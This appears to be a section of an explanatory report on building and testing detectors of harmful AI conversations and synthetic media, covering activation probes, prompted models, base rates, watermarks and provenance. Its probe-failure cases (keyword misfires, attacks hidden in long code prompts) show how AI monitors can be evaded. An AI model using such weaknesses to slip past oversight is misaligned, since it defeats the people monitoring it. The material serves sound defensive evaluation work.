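The choice usually depends on four factors: whether the property lies in the meaning of the content or in the signal; whether a property in the signal survives the steps that turn a file into the model's input; whether there are labeled examples from the sources the monitor will handle; and how the harm from a miss compares with the harm from a false alarm.

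A general-purpose model is better suited to judgments about meaning. For example, judging whether a message asks for help with a crime takes knowledge that such models pick up from broad training. For text, the choice depends on what has to be detected. Leading models now recognize AI-written prose about as well as the detector Pangram, but they have little chance of finding a trait hidden in a list of numbers.

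Simple arithmetic on a model's resizing rules often shows whether a signal survives. If the signal is lost, full-size crops or forensic maps may help, but then someone has to check that the model can interpret them.

Whether a specialized detector is worth having depends on having labeled examples to train it. In Gushchin and colleagues' comparison, detectors clearly outperformed general-purpose models only after training on images from the same dataset as the test images.

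The consequences of errors determine the threshold for flagging content and can also affect whether to use a general-purpose model or a specialized detector. Many false alarms are tolerable when a shop passes suspicious refund claims to an employee, but not when a court might convict someone because of a flagged recording.

### Monitoring conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, studied a property of meaning. They wanted to detect conversations in which an AI system's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the features a deployed model computes anyway, so it doesn't need a second model to read the conversation. Their best design computed

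score = Σₜ αₜ (v · aₜ), with αₜ = exp(q · aₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q · aᵤ)

where aₜ holds the features at token t. Training chooses v, which measures how strongly each token suggests high stakes, and q, which determines how much weight the token gets.

The probe was trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six datasets from other sources. Its AUROC averaged above 0.91, about the same as that of prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8–12 billion parameters, but it used roughly a millionth of the compute. Larger prompted models did better. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%.

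The probe also made mistakes that a reader would avoid. It flagged a question about leaving through an emergency exit with a food delivery as high-stakes, but not when the researchers removed the word "emergency". It missed a request about a signal jammer because it gave most weight to the harmless words "research" and "purposes".

GPT-4o labeled both the training and test conversations, so the scores measure agreement with a general-purpose model. People who checked its labels agreed with most of them. Using a model's labels is reasonable when they depend on what the text means, but it would fail for a low-level artifact that the model can't perceive. Labels for such artifacts have to come from a record of how each file was made.

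### Newer comparisons

The table compares how well two prompted models and three probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The overall error weights different mistakes by how much they matter to Google.

| Monitor | Overall error | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.0% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
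| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Probe with a sliding window | 2.6% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Standard attention probe | 3.5% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

These three probes were trained only on shorter prompts. In a long attack, a harmful request sits among hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code, so averaging over the whole prompt hides it. The sliding-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result. The prompted models had no such training but still handled long prompts, so being general-purpose can help a monitor deal with unfamiliar material.

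Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe and a language model in a cascade. The probe classified the clear cases, and the language model handled the uncertain ones, which were fewer than a tenth of all prompts. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) applied the same principle within a single probe, which computes more complex terms only when the simpler ones give an uncertain result.

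The newest comparison suggests that a specialized detector can also be more accurate when it has enough labeled data. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, November 2026) introduced the Iris Cyber Probe, trained on more than a million labeled passages from sessions with AI agents, and compared it with general-purpose models, including Kimi K3, that read the text. Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a separate validation set.

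| Measure | Iris Cyber Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Isolated harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |

The probe's large lead was on material like its training data. On isolated requests, its d′ was about 2.4, compared with 2.6 for Kimi K3. The figures for coding sessions are less comparable, because the probe scored every token while Kimi K3 judged whole sessions.

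The probe still depended on general-purpose models for its training. It learned from passages that a language model had labeled through a long series of questions about each one, whereas Kimi K3 had a single call per passage. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, and running it on an extra processor reduced the monitored model's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 users. The comparison did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

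### What a low base rate does to an alarm

Suppose a platform reviews 10,000 items and 1% of them are fake, so there are 100 fakes and 9,900 genuine items. A general-purpose model catches 30% of the fakes and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine items. A specialized detector catches 90% and wrongly flags 5%. Precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake, is

precision = πs / [πs + (1 − π)f]

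where π is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate. The table gives the results for each judge alone and for two ways of combining them.

| Rule | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model alone | 30 | 49.5 | 38% |
| Specialized detector alone | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 27 | 2.5 | 92% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 93 | 542 | 15% |
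| Both must flag, correlation of 0.2 | 30 | 33 | 47% |
| Either may flag, correlation of 0.2 | 90 | 512 | 15% |

If the errors are independent, the specialist flags only 5% of the genuine items that the generalist flagged, which leaves two or three false alarms. But the same heavy compression or unusual camera may mislead both judges. If their verdicts have a correlation r within each class, the chance that both flag an item is

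ab + r√[a(1 − a)b(1 − b)]

where a and b are their separate chances of flagging it. With r at only 0.2, the specialist repeats two-thirds of the generalist's false alarms, and precision falls from 92% to 47%. At the greatest possible overlap, requiring both gives the same result as the generalist alone, and accepting either gives the same result as the specialist alone.

The specialist's low precision comes partly from its threshold. Under the usual assumptions, its d′ is 2.9 and the generalist's is 2.1. If the specialist's threshold were strict enough to flag only 0.5% of genuine items, it would catch about 64 fakes with 56% precision. It would then catch more than twice as many fakes as the generalist, with the same number of false alarms.

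At the original thresholds, the generalist's errors cause a total loss of 70M + 49.5F, where M is the loss from a miss and F the loss from a false alarm. The specialist's errors cause a loss of 10M + 495F, so the specialist is the better choice when M is more than about 7.4 times F. Below that ratio, flagging an item only when both models flag it would cause less loss than the generalist alone, if their errors were independent.

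When Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds, they weighted a given rate of false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as the same rate of missed attacks. They weighted false alarms on harmless security questions less than half as heavily as misses, because they considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally.

Published tests rarely have a realistic base rate. McKenzie and colleagues used equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, 30% of their best probe's alarms would be correct, compared with 36% for the best language model. A test like AEGIS, in which about four in five images are fake, overstates precision in use even more.

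### Combining experts that make different errors

Research on face matching shows how much combining judges can help when they make different errors. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, Towler, Dunn and colleagues (2023) used an international proficiency test for forensic scientists, with 13 pairs of photographs of the same person and seven pairs of different people. The average AUROC was 0.91 for 16 forensic examiners, 0.88 for both 37 super-recognizers and ten neural networks built for face recognition, and 0.76 for novices. The differences among the first three groups were not statistically significant.

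The experts reached similar accuracy in different ways. Super-recognizers took about an hour to complete the test, while examiners took almost nine. Nearly a third of the super-recognizers' errors were highly confident claims that photographs of two different people showed the same person, a mistake that no examiner made. Examiners answered "inconclusive" on 9.1% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for super-recognizers, and did so more often on the pairs that super-recognizers tended to get wrong.

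The networks differed from both groups. When two photographs showed different people, the networks tended to give lower similarity ratings to the pairs that people found more alike (an average correlation of −0.19). That figure is imprecise because there were only seven such pairs, but the results of combining the experts also suggest that people and networks relied on different information.

Towler and colleagues averaged the scores of two or three experts at a time. Combinations of people and networks had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99 and almost always beat groups of people alone. Combining networks with each other helped little, probably because they had similar designs and training data. ArcFace, the network that agreed least with the others, produced the largest gains when combined with them.

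Signal detection theory predicts this pattern. If two judges have the same d′ and the random errors in their scores have a correlation r, the average of their scores has

combined d′ = d′ × √[2/(1 + r)]

Two judges that each have an AUROC of 0.88 would reach 0.95 together if their errors were independent, but only 0.89 if their errors had a correlation of 0.8. Averaging their scores keeps information that is lost when combining yes-or-no verdicts, but the scores have to be on comparable scales.

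These networks were specialized, so the study doesn't show how well a general-purpose model would combine with a detector. It does suggest pairing a model that detects visible flaws with a detector of pixel traces, or with a person, instead of a second general-purpose model. The SLED-1400 results also suggest this, because the general-purpose models' errors overlapped much more with each other than with people's.

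### How to test a monitor

A threshold that works on one kind of material may not work on another. At the threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless sessions, the Iris Cyber Probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test but only 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions. An organization therefore has to test a monitor on material like its own.

The test needs items whose origin the tester knows for certain, as in the fingerprint experiments. Genuine items can come from cameras or microphones the organization controls, and the tester can make fakes with each generator whose output the monitor is likely to receive. Real and fake items should match in subject, size and file format. The tester then mixes them into ordinary traffic, so that human reviewers don't know which items belong to the test, and gives the monitor only the information it would have in normal use.

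Confirming a low false-alarm rate requires testing many genuine items. None of the models flagged any of the 200 real photographs in SLED-1400, but their true false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 1.9%. At that rate, a model would wrongly flag almost 190 of the 9,900 genuine items in the invented example. Alfano and colleagues had 3,217 harmless coding sessions, so a monitor that flagged none of them probably had a false-alarm rate below 0.12%.

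The tester should choose the threshold on one set of items and measure performance on another. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) does this in its benchmark and treats each source image, rather than each altered copy, as the unit of evidence. Ten compressed versions of one photograph tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 photographs in ten versions each are much weaker evidence than 2,000 separate photographs. The paper also reports that some watermark readers gave different results on two types of processor, which converted colors differently. The test should therefore run on the same system that will do the monitoring.

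The results table should have one row for each generator, language, camera or other source. "Unsure" answers should count in the total and have their own column. A model that answers 60% of cases and gets 95% of those right correctly answers only 57% of all cases. If a person reviews the rest, that work is part of the monitor's cost.

A series of planted artifacts can show how faint a trace the monitor is able to detect. Let x be a genuine photograph and y its autoencoder copy, like those that Pandey made. The tester mixes them pixel by pixel:

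image at strength k = x + k(y − x)

As the trace's strength, k, drops from 1 to ½, ¼ and finally 0, the share of images flagged should fall to the ordinary false-alarm rate. The files should keep enough precision to store the faint differences. In an ordinary 8-bit image, the software rounds a difference of one brightness level to zero at quarter strength.

Running a specialized detector on the same series helps show where a general-purpose model fails. Suppose the detector flags 90% of half-strength images, both before and after the model's usual resizing, while the model flags no more of them than of untouched photographs. The trace then survives resizing, so the fault lies in the model's encoder or readout. If the detector also fails after resizing, the trace may never have reached the model.

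Each time a monitor checks a long conversation, it has another chance to raise a false alarm. With 200 independent checks per session, a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per check would interrupt 63% of harmless sessions. Testers should therefore count false alarms in the unit users experience, such as interrupted sessions, and test whether the resulting interventions help. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites evidence that a monitor with an AUROC of 0.94 can make outcomes worse once people or software act on its alarms.

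A monitor's test results go out of date when the generators change, and can also do so when the monitor's own components change. An activation probe uses one model's internal features, so an update to that model can make the probe unreliable even if the inputs stay the same. Rerunning a fixed set of test items shows whether the monitor has changed, and testing samples from each new generator shows whether the fakes have changed.

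### When no natural trace remains

A perfect generator would leave no artifacts for a detector to find. The alternative to detection is to attach evidence of origin to the content. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) describes signed provenance data and invisible watermarks as the main methods.

Signed provenance data is a record of how a file was made and edited. Under the open standard C2PA, a camera or generator attaches this record and adds a digital signature that depends on both the record and the file. Any later change to either makes the signature invalid. A valid signature shows who signed the file but does not prove that the file depicts the scene accurately or that the signer was honest.

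The record is easy to lose, because screenshots don't preserve it and some social networks remove it during upload. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that people would be deterred from removing the record only if checkers treated a missing one as suspicious. Genuine photographs would then need signed records too, and most still lack them.

An invisible watermark slightly changes the pixels or sound so that a matching decoder can read a hidden message. The watermark can survive when software removes the signed record, but its detector can also raise false alarms. In the October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, the standard detectors for TrustMark, an open watermark, reported a mark in 5.9–15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the version.

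They recommend checking for a particular expected message instead. If the bits read from an unmarked image are random, the chance that at least k of n match the expected message is

Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n bits. With a 32-bit message, requiring 30 matching bits gives a false match about once in eight million tries. The checker has to know which message to expect, however, and each additional message it tries is another chance of a false match.

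Another option is to register a content fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, and look for similar codes later. This doesn't change the file, but the risk of a false match grows with the number of registered files. At one false match per ten million comparisons, a search through a million files produces an average of 0.1 false matches. At that false-match rate per comparison, the best methods in the benchmark recognized up to 75.5% of altered images. When Kazempourradi and colleagues tried watermarks and fingerprints on the same attacked images, at least one of the two worked on 69% of the images. However, adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint so much that 62% of images no longer matched their originals.

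Marked content should become more common in the European Union, where the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form. The European Commission has issued voluntary guidance for complying with the Act's rules, which took effect on August 2 (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for systems already on the market ended on December 2, and that violations can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

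Tools for reading the marks are also spreading. In October 2026, Google opened a public website that detects SynthID watermarks in content made with its own AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). The site covers four companies. Finding no watermark doesn't prove that a person made the file (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

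Suppose 60% of the fakes that reach a platform carry a readable mark, and 1% of all items are fake. If a scan finds no mark, the chance that an item is fake falls only from 1% to 0.4%. Even that drop is optimistic if someone is trying to deceive the platform, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark. Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from open-source generators will carry no mark, and that skilled attackers will be able to defeat every marking method.

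Marks can also mislead people about genuine content. Someone who wants to discredit a real photograph can have an AI system make a nearly identical copy, then use a correct finding that the copy is synthetic to cast doubt on the original. Young and colleagues recommend linking the two main methods, watermarks and signed records, so that the watermark leads back to the record even after the file has lost it. They also argue that only a signature on the original file reliably protects it against a false claim that it is fake.

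For unmarked files, the checker has to rely on natural traces. Young and colleagues estimate that proprietary detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody has tried to disguise the fakes. If that accuracy held for both fakes and genuine items, and 1% of all items were fake, only about 16% of flagged items would be fake.
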